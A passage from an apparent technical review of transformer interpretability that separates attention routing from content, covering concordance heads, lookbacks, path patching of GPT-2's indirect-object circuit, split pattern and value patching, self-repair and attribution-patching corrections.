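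A program that predicts where a head attends is also weak evidence about why it attends there. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 small, the best match was a program written for some other head. A program may make its predictions from different information than the query and key use, and it could then fail on text where the two kinds of information are not correlated.

### Heads that signal by attending

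Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence that it does.

Instead, two sets of heads attend from the colour word back to "banana". The yellow–banana pair raises the scores of the "concordance heads" and lowers those of the "discordance heads", and the red–banana pair does the reverse. When a concordance head attends to "banana", its OV circuit turns generic features of the noun into a feature for plausible properties, which leads to "Yes". A discordance head turns similar input into a feature for discordant statements, which leads to "No".

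"Banana" comes before the colour word, so the causal mask ensures that the vectors at "banana" are identical in the two prompts and contain no information about whether the statement is true. At full attention, each head would therefore write the same vector from "banana" in both prompts. If a concordance head gave "banana" a weight of 0.7 after "yellow" and 0.1 after "red", it would add 0.7 or 0.1 times that vector. In the three-term split, the change in what the head takes from "banana" is all routing.

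The interventions support this account. Kamath and colleagues edited only the query side of these heads, suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either type could also reverse the answer.

The same heads seem to check arithmetic. For "18+5=23", they attend from "23" to "5", and features for numbers five apart drive the match. The model appears to recognise a familiar interval without calculating the sum. Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary, and they don't yet know which properties these heads can check or exactly which input the heads' OV circuits use.

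### Lookbacks

In a concordance head, the routing conveys the information. Another mechanism, like induction, uses one piece of information first as content and then for routing. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about simple stories. In one story, Bob fills a container with beer, Carla then fills another with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes her container holds.

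They found a pattern they call a lookback. The model copies a piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside some useful information, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, sits at a later token. The pointer shapes the later token's query and the address shapes the earlier token's key, so the later token attends to the earlier one and retrieves the payload through the OV circuit. In an induction head, only the earlier token needs a copy, because the later token is itself a repeat of the copied word.

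The reference information is an ordering ID, a label that records whether a character, object or drink came first or second in the story. Answering the question takes two lookbacks:

| | Pointer, at the final token | Address, at the drink | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding lookback | Ordering IDs of the character and object in the question | The same character and object IDs | Ordering ID of the drink |
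| Answer lookback | Ordering ID of the drink | The same drink ID | The drink itself |

The drink's ordering ID is content in the first lookback. In the second, it determines where the model reads.

To test this, Prakash and colleagues used a second story with the characters and objects in the opposite order and with new drinks. Its answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They copied the final token's residual vector from this story into the original one, one layer at a time. When they copied it after layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", as expected if the vector already contained the drink. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer", which is the answer to neither story. At that depth the vector apparently contained only the drink's position, "first", and the first drink in the original story was beer.

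A third lookback handles sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." Patching the sentence alone changed the answer up to about layer 23, and patching the question and answer tokens alone changed it only after layer 31. Between those layers, neither patch alone changed the answer, but applying both did. The pointer and the address must match, so changing only one breaks the match. A researcher who tried each position separately at layer 27 would have wrongly concluded that neither mattered.

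Prakash and colleagues used 80 stories per experiment, all of which the model answered correctly. They patched residual vectors and subspaces of those vectors, not attention patterns. They therefore located the pointers and payloads directly, but inferred from the timing and the answers that attention heads do the matching.

### Whether these cases refute the separation

On one reading, concordance heads and ordering IDs don't fit the distinction between routing, as where information comes from, and content, as what the information is. The information concordance heads output is not present at the place they read from. An ordering ID is the information itself at one step, and the same ID specifies where information comes from at the next.

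Training may also tie routing and content together. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues compared features trained to represent both what is moved and which heads move it with features trained to represent only what is present at a position. The first kind were somewhat easier to interpret as descriptions of attention, and usually more accurate for a given number of active features. They concluded that routing and content are probably coupled and should be studied jointly, though they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. They also found that restricting each feature to a single head usually required two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. If that is right, explaining routing and content one head at a time may divide the computation in the wrong place.

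On the other reading, these cases can't be understood without separating routing from content. As with induction heads, routing and content are roles at a particular head, so an ordering ID can be content at one head and routing at another. A researcher who recorded only that patching the final token changed the answer from "coffee" would have treated layers 40 and 60 alike. The difference between the new answers, "beer" and "tea", shows that the model had retrieved a pointer at one layer and the drink itself at the other. For the banana question, tracing content alone led back to much the same kinds of noun features in both prompts, which didn't explain the opposite answers.

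The two readings disagree less than they seem to, because they reject different things. The evidence counts against sorting information, or whole heads, into a "where" kind and a "what" kind, but not against reporting both factors of a head's output. The banana question shows why both are needed. Increased attention to "banana" pushes the answer towards "Yes" in a concordance head and towards "No" in a discordance head. Only the OV circuits distinguish the two heads, so even when the routing carries the information, a researcher has to know what the head writes to interpret it.

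## Path patching and the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

The methods in the previous section trace one head's attention score back to the components that influenced it. Path patching tests such a connection by changing what one component passes to another, leaving the first component's other effects alone, and measuring how the output changes. Wang and colleagues introduced it to explain how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John, a task they call indirect-object identification. Their explanation depends on separating routing from content, because some of the most important heads determine which name the model outputs without supplying that name.

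### Direct and total effects

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* illustrates the idea with a three-node graph in which component B affects the output O both directly and through component A. Suppose, with numbers invented here, that B outputs $b$, A computes $a = 3b$, and the final output is $o = 2b + a$. On the original prompt $b = 1$, so $a = 3$ and $o = 5$. On a contrast prompt $b = 0$.

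| What receives the new value of $b$ | $a$ | $o$ | Fall in $o$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and O (total effect) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Only O (direct effect) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Only A (indirect effect) | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Ordinary activation patching measures the total effect. Path patching measures one of the other two.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here only because the output is a sum. If the output were $b \times a$ instead, it would fall from 3 to 0 in all three cases, so the two partial effects would add up to twice the total. An attention head multiplies weights by contents, so the effects that reach it through its query and through its values may not add up to the total either.

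The two kinds of effect can also differ greatly in a real model. The name mover heads have some of the largest direct effects on GPT-2 small's answer, yet knocking out all three at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because of the compensation described earlier.

### The procedure

Path patching needs an original prompt and a contrast prompt. For the contrast, Wang and colleagues used the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", in which no name is repeated. To measure how a sender head affects the query of a later receiver head, they ran the model four times:

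1. Run the model on the contrast prompt and save the sender's output.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save the output of every head.
3. Run it on the original prompt with the sender's output from the contrast prompt and every other head frozen at its saved output. Recompute the MLPs and normalisation as usual. Save the query that the receiver would compute from the resulting residual stream.
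4. Run it on the original prompt again, replacing only the receiver's query with the one just saved. Compute everything after that as usual and record the logit difference.

The result is how much the logit difference changes from an ordinary run, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Freezing the other heads in step 3 blocks any route from the sender to the receiver through a third head. In step 4 the sender writes its original output, so only the receiver gets the changed signal. The same procedure works if the receiver is a key, a value or the final residual vector. Because step 3 recomputes the MLPs, an effect that passes through an MLP still counts as direct.

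*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) generalised the method to test a whole explanation at once. The researcher lists the paths that supposedly matter, then runs a rewritten version of the network in which every path has its own copy of the input. The listed paths receive the original prompt, and all the others receive the contrast prompt. If the explanation is right, the output should barely change. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, changed one path and checked whether the output got worse.

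### How GPT-2 small selects the name

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer, first patching the path from each head to the final residual vector. Only a few late heads had a large effect. Three raised the logit of the correct name relative to the other name, and two lowered it.

The three helpful heads attend mostly to the correct name. To find out what they do with it, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at each name, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and converted the result to logits. This measures the head's content independently of its attention pattern. The name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. They call these three heads name mover heads. The two harmful heads, which they call negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to.

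A name mover will copy "John" as readily as "Mary", so the answer depends on where it attends. To attend to the right name, it needs information about which name is repeated, which could enter through its query, keys or values. Wang and colleagues expected it to enter through the query. Both names first appear before the second "John", so the causal mask ensures the keys and values at those two positions are the same whichever name is repeated later. The model computes the query at the final "to", after the repetition.

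Wang and colleagues therefore patched the path from each earlier head to the name movers' queries. Four heads in the middle layers had a significant effect. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". They called these four "S-inhibition heads" because the heads inhibit attention to the subject of the sentence, here "John".

The S-inhibition heads attend from the final position to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. Their output could identify the repeated name ("avoid John") or the place where it first appeared ("avoid the second name in the sentence"). Wang and colleagues call these a token signal and a position signal, respectively. In ordinary sentences, both signals always identify the same name.

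To separate them, Wang and colleagues ran the model on altered sentences and patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those runs into the original run. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is still John, but it now comes first, so only the position signal is inverted. In "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the repeated name is again the second one but is now Mary, so only the token signal is inverted. Replacing both names throughout with unrelated ones keeps the position signal and makes the token signal irrelevant. The table gives the average logit difference after each patch, where a positive number favours the correct name:

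| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal alone was enough to make the model prefer the wrong name, while inverting the token signal alone halved its preference for the right one. If $S_{pos}$ and $S_{tok}$ are 1 for an original signal and −1 for an inverted one, with $S_{tok} = 0$ for unrelated names, the results are close to

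$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$$

with an average error of 7% of the unpatched value.

The row for unrelated names is the best evidence that the S-inhibition heads don't supply the answer. In that row, the heads' outputs came from sentences that contained neither Mary nor John, yet the model still scored "Mary" 2.45 higher than "John". When the position signal was also inverted, the model scored "John" 1.96 higher. These patches replaced the heads' whole output, so the numbers include any effects that bypass the name movers. But Wang and colleagues also recorded the name movers' attention, and the two signals accounted for the full average difference between attention to "Mary" and attention to the first "John".

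The position signal seems to be relative. Adding text before the sentence in the altered prompts left the patched logit difference at 3.57, compared with 3.56 without a patch. Wang and colleagues could not say more exactly what either signal encodes.

The position signal comes from earlier heads, some of them induction heads, that attend from the second "John" to the first "John" or to the word after it. Path patching showed that these earlier heads affect the S-inhibition heads mainly through the values. Patching the earlier heads' outputs from sentences with an altered position signal produced at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads directly, while changing the names but not their positions produced less than 8%. So the position of the first "John" is content for the S-inhibition heads, whose output then determines routing for the name movers, much as an ordering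 ID does in a lookback.

### What would be lost without the query label

The model kept most of its preference for "Mary" when outputs from a sentence about two other people replaced those of the S-inhibition heads. This is evidence against the idea that the S-inhibition heads work out the answer and pass "Mary" to the name mover heads to output, since the replacement should then have destroyed the preference. Wang and colleagues' finding that patching the connection between the two groups of heads makes "Mary" less likely would not, alone, count against that idea, because it fits both accounts.

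Summaries of the circuit sometimes omit this detail. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a description by GPT-5 in which the S-inhibition heads identify the subject's name and "actively suppress its logit at the final position". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes them as suppressing the wrong answer. Suppression is a fair description of the overall effect, but it could mean that the heads lower the logit of "John" themselves. To do that, they would need information about which name it was, and patching in a position signal from a sentence with different names could not reverse the answer.

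In this circuit, recording token positions would have been nearly as informative as recording the type of input (query, key or value). The S-inhibition heads write at the final position, and the causal mask prevents anything written there from reaching the key or value at "Mary". Their output can therefore change how much a name mover takes from "Mary" only through the query, or through the key at the final position, which affects how much attention is left for "Mary". Positions are less informative when the sender writes at the same position that the receiver reads from, as a previous-token head does for an induction head, because the sender could then alter the key, the value or both.

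An unlabelled edge from head A to head B supports the claim that something A writes differs between the two prompts and affects the output through B. This is enough to shortlist heads for study or to decide which connections to keep when shrinking a model. It doesn't show whether A redirects B's attention or supplies the information B passes on. It also doesn't show whether a repair should change B's attention weights or the content B reads.

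An edge's label shows whether the sender affects the receiving head's routing, through its query or key, or its content, through its value, as with Q-, K- and V-composition. But the label doesn't show which position gained attention or what information the signal contains. Wang and colleagues learned the position from the attention patterns and needed the altered sentences to identify the information. The label also describes the effect of only one sender, whereas transplanting a head's whole attention pattern or all of its values tests the combined effect of everything upstream.

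### Query, key and value edges in other studies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used labelled edges to test the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model. On that account, the query input depends only on the current token, the value input only on the token being copied, and the key input only on the previous-token head's output. They scored each of these claims on a scale where 0% is as inaccurate as treating the induction heads' inputs as irrelevant and 100% matches the model's loss exactly on every token.

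| Input to the induction heads | Original claim | With all first-layer heads, at the relevant position |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64% | 86% |
| Query | 49% | 73% |
| Key | 53% | 56% |
| All three together | 28% | 49% |

In the right-hand column, each input can also use what the other first-layer heads take from the relevant token. This raised the scores for the query and the value much more than for the key, which showed Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues where the account was still incomplete. A single score for the first layer's effect on the induction heads would not have shown which input to investigate. They found that the model matched sequences of up to three tokens instead of one, and that one of its induction heads also attended to words that tend to be repeated, whatever came before them. Allowing for both raised the overall score to 73.5%.

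ACDC, the automated method introduced earlier, can make the same distinction. It starts with the full graph of a model and works back from the output. At each edge, it substitutes the value from a contrast prompt and measures how much further the output probabilities move from those of the full model. If the increase is below a threshold, it removes the edge permanently. The researcher chooses whether a node is a whole head or a separate query, key or value. With heads divided into queries, keys and values, the graph of GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges, and Wang and colleagues' circuit contains 1,041 of them.

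The ACDC paper's main illustration is a run on the name task that did not separate each head's query, key and value inputs. It recovered nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. The resulting diagram shows that S-inhibition heads connect to name movers, but not that they do so through the query.

*APP* (2025) describes path patching as one of the most widely used techniques for finding circuits and proposes a faster version. Papers from 2025 and 2026 still differ in how they define an edge. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives each attention connection between two positions three edges, one for the query, one for the key and one for the value. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) also counts three edges into every head. By contrast, *Query Circuits* (2025) defines an edge as the output of one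 head or MLP feeding into a later one. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines path patching for a connection from component $i$ to component $j$, where the output of $i$ is "one of" the inputs of $j$, but does not specify which input.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) separates the three inputs in its experiments but, for simplicity, not in its figures. A reader who sees only the figures can't tell whether an edge represents steering or copying.

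### Contrast prompts and artificial states

Like other forms of patching, path patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which it continues with a number 88.1% of the time. Giving one head the input from a prompt with a different number left the rate at 88.0%, but adding random noise to the number's embedding before it reached the head lowered the rate to 82.5%. They suggest that the head helps register that the token is a number, which path patching could not detect because both prompts contained one.

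Wang and colleagues' contrast prompts all call for a name, so the circuit leaves out whatever makes the model output a name rather than another kind of word. Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts has no correct circuit until the researcher also specifies what replaces the removed activations. The contrast prompts also removed the token and position signals together, so Wang and colleagues needed further experiments to separate them.

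Another objection is that path patching can create combinations of activations that no real sentence would produce. When the procedure patches a single S-inhibition head and freezes the others, the name mover's query reflects that head's output from a sentence with three names and the other heads' outputs from a sentence with a repeated name. The measured effect therefore shows how the components are connected, but it doesn't directly predict the model's behaviour on any sentence. Redundancy makes such results harder to interpret. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which several identical components decide an output by majority vote. Any majority of them would appear to explain the output fully, although the model uses them all.

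Wang and colleagues also tested their explanation on unmodified runs. If the model finds the answer by avoiding a repeated name, repeating the correct name should cause more errors. They repeated it by adding a sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the one that names both people and the one in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one in 23.4% of these passages, up from 0.7% for the usual sentences. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. This is good evidence that detecting repetition matters in ordinary runs, but weaker evidence for the role of the particular heads, since Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand how the model processes them.

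### How complete the circuit is

The full circuit has 26 heads. It kept 87% of the model's logit difference when Wang and colleagues replaced every other head with its average output. They also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, and the two stayed similar when the heads were chosen at random or by type. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit omits components that can have a large effect.

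Miller and colleagues found that the 87% figure depends on how it is measured. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing whole heads. Miller and colleagues instead replaced individual connections at specific positions, which matches the description more closely. The median score was then well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model does. Other reasonable choices of method gave scores below 0%. Even with a fixed method, scores varied widely between prompts.

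A circuit can also score well on average but fail to explain the model's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) collected the 884 sentences out of 100,000 on which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name. The circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong, where the circuit usually gave the correct answer. Zhang, Geng and colleagues then searched for omitted heads and added back 63 combinations of head and position. On new sentences, this raised agreement on errors from 14% to 75%, so that the circuit reproduced 137 more errors, and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 percentage points.

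Most of these errors were routing failures. The added heads changed the S-inhibition heads' output. When Zhang and colleagues passed only this change to the name movers' queries, with keys and values fixed, the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. The object in the sentence was part of the cause. Giving the added heads information from a version with "snack" in place of an object such as "bone" restored the correct name in 107 cases, though it is unclear why the object matters.

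Changing only the name movers' keys at the correct name reproduced 35 of the errors, while changing the keys anywhere else reproduced none. Wang and colleagues had set these keys aside because they were unlikely to contain much information about the task. The keys can't encode which name will be repeated, but they can make a name easier or harder to retrieve. An edge that didn't distinguish keys from queries would have merged the two problems, although the key problem arises from how the model processes the name and the query problem arises partly from the object.

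These results show that the circuit is less complete than one would expect from the 87% figure, but they support its central claim, since the S-inhibition heads direct the name movers even when the model is wrong. The circuit remains a standard test case. *IBCircuit* (2026), for example, evaluates its new discovery method partly by whether it reproduces circuits from earlier work, including this one.

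A circuit's list of edges may not be the only correct one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, varying how common the copied words were. The circuits for common and rare words had different edges but worked about equally well on each other's prompts, so an edge's absence from a discovered circuit is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. The paper also found that keeping all the outgoing connections of the selected components, as many studies do, can raise a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges.

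Other models may also divide the work differently. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, replaced heads' outputs at the final position with those from a sentence in which the other name was repeated. They looked for the smallest set of heads that switched the answer on more than 90% of prompts. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while five models with the same architecture but different random starting points needed two each. Across ten training runs of Pythia-160m, another small model, the smallest sets found had between one and five heads, although every run was at least 91% accurate. Each replacement changed a head's whole output, so the counts don't show how many of these heads steer attention and how many copy the name.

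## Patching attention patterns and values separately

Path patching changes what one earlier component passes to a head. To separate the effects of routing and content for the whole head, researchers take its attention pattern from one run and its values from another, recompute its output from the two, and observe how the model behaves.

### Four conditions for one head

The test needs two runs whose token positions line up. The researcher alters the target run, using replacements from the source run. Let $A_j$ and $c_j$ be the head's attention weights and contents in the target run, and $A'_j$ and $c'_j$ those in the source run. The model computes everything after the head as usual.

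| Condition | Weights from | Values from | Head writes | Change in model output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | target | target | $\sum_j A_j c_j$ | 0 |
| Pattern-only | source | target | $\sum_j A'_j c_j$ | $E_P$ |
| Value-only | target | source | $\sum_j A_j c'_j$ | $E_V$ |
| Full output | source | source | $\sum_j A'_j c'_j$ | $E_F$ |

The last row is ordinary activation patching of a head. The interaction is the effect of the full patch minus the effects of the two partial patches, $I = E_F - E_P - E_V$.

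If $E_P$ is close to $E_F$ and $E_V$ is near zero, the head affects the output mainly because it reads from different positions in the two runs. If $E_V$ is close to $E_F$ and $E_P$ is near zero, the head affects the output mainly because the positions it reads from hold different content. When both partial effects are small and the full effect is large, the head probably has to move its attention to a position whose content has also changed.

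Both partial effects can also be large. Suppose the weights go from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1) and the contents from (2, 0) to (2, 2). The head's output starts at 0.2. The pattern-only patch raises it to 1.8, and the value-only patch and the full patch each raise it to 2.0. Either change alone produces most or all of the full effect, so the partial effects of 1.6 and 1.8 add up to almost twice the full effect of 1.8, and the interaction is −1.6. If the partial effects have opposite signs, they can cancel, and the head may then appear to do nothing under ordinary patching.

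Like the interaction inside the head, nonlinear later layers can keep the partial effects from adding up to the full effect. Suppose an MLP neuron responds only when its input rises by more than 3. If each partial patch raises the input by 2 and the full patch raises it by 4, only the full patch has an effect through that neuron. So $I$ can differ from zero even when the changes in the head's own output add up exactly.

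As with the three-term split, whether the interaction counts as routing depends on the direction of the patch. Many experiments keep the old attention pattern while everything else changes, and report how much of an effect disappears. That amount is $E_F - E_V$, which equals $E_P + I$, so the interaction is counted as routing.

### Counting symbols

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) ran both partial patches on Pythia-410M, a small language model. Their prompts contained 200 symbols, each B or C, followed by 50 As and a request to answer "various" or "successful", neither of which is correct. They measured how much the logit difference between the two words changed when the prompt contained 150 Bs and 50 Cs instead of 50 Bs and 150 Cs, and called this the count effect. They then searched for small sets of heads whose outputs at the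 final position accounted for this effect.

They scored each patch by how closely it reproduced the count effect:

$$\text{match} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the count effect and $\Gamma$ is the change that the patch produces. A perfect patch scores 1. The score penalises overshooting, so patches that produce 80% and 120% of the effect both score 0.8.

| Order of the symbols | Heads patched | Pattern-only | Value-only |
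|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 1 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Alternating, then the surplus | 3 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Random | 3 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Cs first | 3 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

In the first three arrangements, most of the effect came from the values. When the Cs came first, patching either the attention pattern or the values recovered a large part of the effect, and patching the pattern recovered slightly more.

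With the Bs first, a single head accounted for nearly all of the count effect, and patching its full output scored 0.97, which gives all four conditions for one head. A patch's share of the effect is never smaller than its match score, so the effects of the two partial patches add up to at least 0.35 + 0.88 = 1.23 times the count effect. The full patch produced at most about 1.03 times the count effect. The interaction is therefore negative, so the pattern and the values partly duplicate each other. Li and colleagues warn against reading the two scores as an additive split.

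The prompts themselves favour content over routing. With the Bs first, positions 51 to 150 hold Cs in one prompt and Bs in the other, so a head that spread its attention evenly over the symbols would have the same pattern in both prompts but read different content. This also makes summaries of attention misleading, because attention to Bs can rise without a change of routing. In the same head, attention to Bs relative to Cs rose by 0.42 when there were more Bs, but some increase would occur even with an unchanged pattern, because three times as many positions hold a B. The same positions change when the Cs come first, so the design doesn't explain why routing mattered more there. The heads were different, and Li and colleagues patched only three of the twelve they had selected.

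### Patches that predict different answers

A recovery score measures how far an answer moved but not what information moved it. A better design gives each patch a different predicted answer. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, did this with looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times in a row. Their prompts listed the next node for each node in a graph, and the model had to follow these links.

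Suppose the model is at node C in the source run, where C leads to D. In the target run, it is at A, where A leads to B and C leads to E. Without a patch, the model answers B in the target run. If only the source's attention pattern is patched in, the head should read the target's entry for C and return E. If the head's full output from the source is patched in, it should return D. In small models trained on this task, the pattern-only patch produced E in 77.8% of cases and the full patch produced D in 80.9%. In Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model that read sentences about people passing on a letter, the figures were 71.1% and 93.8%. Both patches made B less likely, so Wu and colleagues could not have distinguished them by recording only that change.

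They also used pattern patches to study how a form of steering works. They trained a linear map that alters the residual stream between loops, so that the unchanged layers take the model one link further. In the graph models, steering raised accuracy from 39.2% to 99.7%. Putting steered patterns into unsteered runs raised accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, and putting unsteered patterns into steered runs lowered it from 99.7% to 68.1%. The patterns thus account for about 22 or 32 of the 60.5 percentage points gained, depending on the measure. The result was much clearer in Ouro, where steering gave 251 correct answers out of 256, steered patterns alone gave 248, and steered values alone gave none.

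In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) divided the attention pattern further by patching queries and keys separately. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text. Each image was a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and each question had the form "What is the letter inside the star?" The source and target runs differed in both the image and the shape named in the question. Gandikota and colleagues chose the letters so that each kind of transferred information led to a different answer.

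They first patched heads at the shape word, here "star". In every case below, the model still read the final letter from the target's image.

| Taken from the source run | Expected answer | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Letter beside the shape that the source question asks for | 81.0% |
| Keys of the image | Letter in the panel where the source image has the target's shape | 83.1% |
| Queries and keys | Letter in the panel that answers the source question | 95.0% |
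| Values of the image | No change | 95.4% |

The queries encode the request, and the keys encode the layout of the image. The model has to match queries to keys to find the panel that answers the source question, so patching only one of them does not direct it to that panel.

According to Gandikota and colleagues, the content these heads take from a panel is its location. A given panel has the same location in both images, so patching could not reveal any difference, and the last row does not show that the heads move no content. A second group, the "relay heads", carries the location from the shape word to the colon where the answer forms. Replacing the values that 16 relay heads read, with their queries and keys unchanged, gave the letter from the source's panel in 87.5% of cases, which shows that the location matters as content. The location then determines where in the image later heads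 read, much as in a lookback.

### Self-repair

All four conditions are measured at the model's final output, so the results can be affected by self-repair, the compensation seen after the name mover heads were ablated. *The Hydra Effect* reports self-repair for whole attention layers, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures it for single heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. For many heads in later layers, ablation lowered the logit by less than the head's direct contribution, although the compensation was rarely complete.

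Compensation by later heads can distort the comparison between routing and content. Suppose a pattern-only patch removes 4 from a head's direct contribution to a logit, and later heads restore 3. A value-only patch removes 2, and later heads restore none of it. The logit falls by 1 under the pattern patch and by 2 under the value patch, so content appears twice as important as routing, even though the pattern patch changed the head's direct contribution twice as much.

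Other heads may compensate by changing their routing. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined GPT-2 small on the name task after removing the three name mover heads. The two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the self-repair. The name movers' output also affected how much several later heads attended to the names.

One precaution is to report the change in the patched head's direct contribution alongside the change in the model's output. The difference shows how much later components added or took away. Another precaution is to repeat the patch with the later heads frozen, as path patching does. This isolates the head's effect better but is less realistic, because the model would normally compensate for the patch.

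### Saturated attention

Testing the four conditions on every head requires many runs of a large model, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. Attribution patching estimates a component's effect by multiplying the difference between its source and target activations by the gradient of the output with respect to the component's activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component.

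The estimate assumes that the output responds linearly, but softmax is nonlinear. Suppose a head can attend to two positions, and the first scores 6 higher than the second. The first position then has a weight of 0.998, and the slope of that weight with respect to the score gap is only 0.0025. If patching the query changes the gap from 6 to −2, the gradient estimate is that the weight will fall by 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. It actually falls by 0.88, to 0.12, so the head now attends mostly to the second position.

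When attention is saturated, the softmax's gradient is close to zero, so attribution patching can miss the effect of changing queries or keys. It is less likely to miss the effect of changing values, because a head's output is linear in its values when the attention weights are fixed. A study that ranked queries, keys and values by attribution patching could therefore conclude that content matters more than routing merely because the heads were attending sharply.

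In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) proposed a correction called AtP\*. It recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key to get the true change in attention weights, and uses gradients only for the computation after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In a test on Pythia-12B, many of the important components that ordinary attribution patching ranked too low were queries and keys whose patches changed attention substantially. Recomputing the softmax accounted for most of AtP\*'s improvement.

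A second error arises when a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel. A small error in either estimate can then make the total look close to zero. AtP\* repeats the backward pass, removing the gradient through a different layer each time, so that the cancellation doesn't hide the component in every pass. Both corrections matter because researchers usually use attribution patching to choose which components to test properly. They can discover that a component was ranked too high when they test it, but they won't test the components that were ranked too low.

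### Learned directions that raise attention

The patches described so far copy something the model computed. In distributed alignment search (DAS), the researcher instead trains a direction in activation space so that copying only the part of the source activation along that direction makes the target run give the source's answer. Researchers have often taken a larger effect as stronger evidence that the direction represents the concept.

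*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) objects that such a direction can combine a part that differs between the prompts but never affects the output with a part that could affect the output but doesn't differ between the prompts. Patching it then activates a pathway that the model was not using, which the paper calls an illusion. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that this definition of an illusion also rules out good explanations, and that the reported cases resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions.

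Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared learned directions with copying the whole state at the same place. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and target states and $w$ the gradient of the output. To first order, meaning that one treats the output as linear in the change, copying the whole state has an effect of $w^\top\Delta$. For any full set of perpendicular unit directions $d_k$,

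$$w^\top\Delta = \sum_k (w^\top d_k)(d_k^\top\Delta)$$

Each term is the effect of copying along one direction, so the terms add up to the effect of copying the whole. One term can exceed that sum only if the others sum to a negative number.

In their two-dimensional example, $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Copying the whole state has an effect of 1. Copying along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, because it also moves the state by 0.354 along the second coordinate, which the prompts didn't change. Copying along the perpendicular direction reverses that shift and has an effect of −0.207. The larger effect therefore doesn't show that the halfway direction isolates the concept better. If $w = (0, 1)$, copying the whole state has no effect, but copying along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, which has the form of the illusion that Makelov and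 colleagues described.

The same arithmetic applies to attention scores. Let $a$ be the gradient of a head's score for the patched position. If $a$ is perpendicular to $\Delta$, copying the whole state leaves the head's attention unchanged to first order. Copying along a single direction can still raise the score by up to half the product of the lengths of $a$ and $\Delta$. If that product is 12, the score can rise by 6, which raises an attention weight of 0.01 to 0.80 when the other scores are fixed. The head then attends mostly to a position that received little attention in both original runs.

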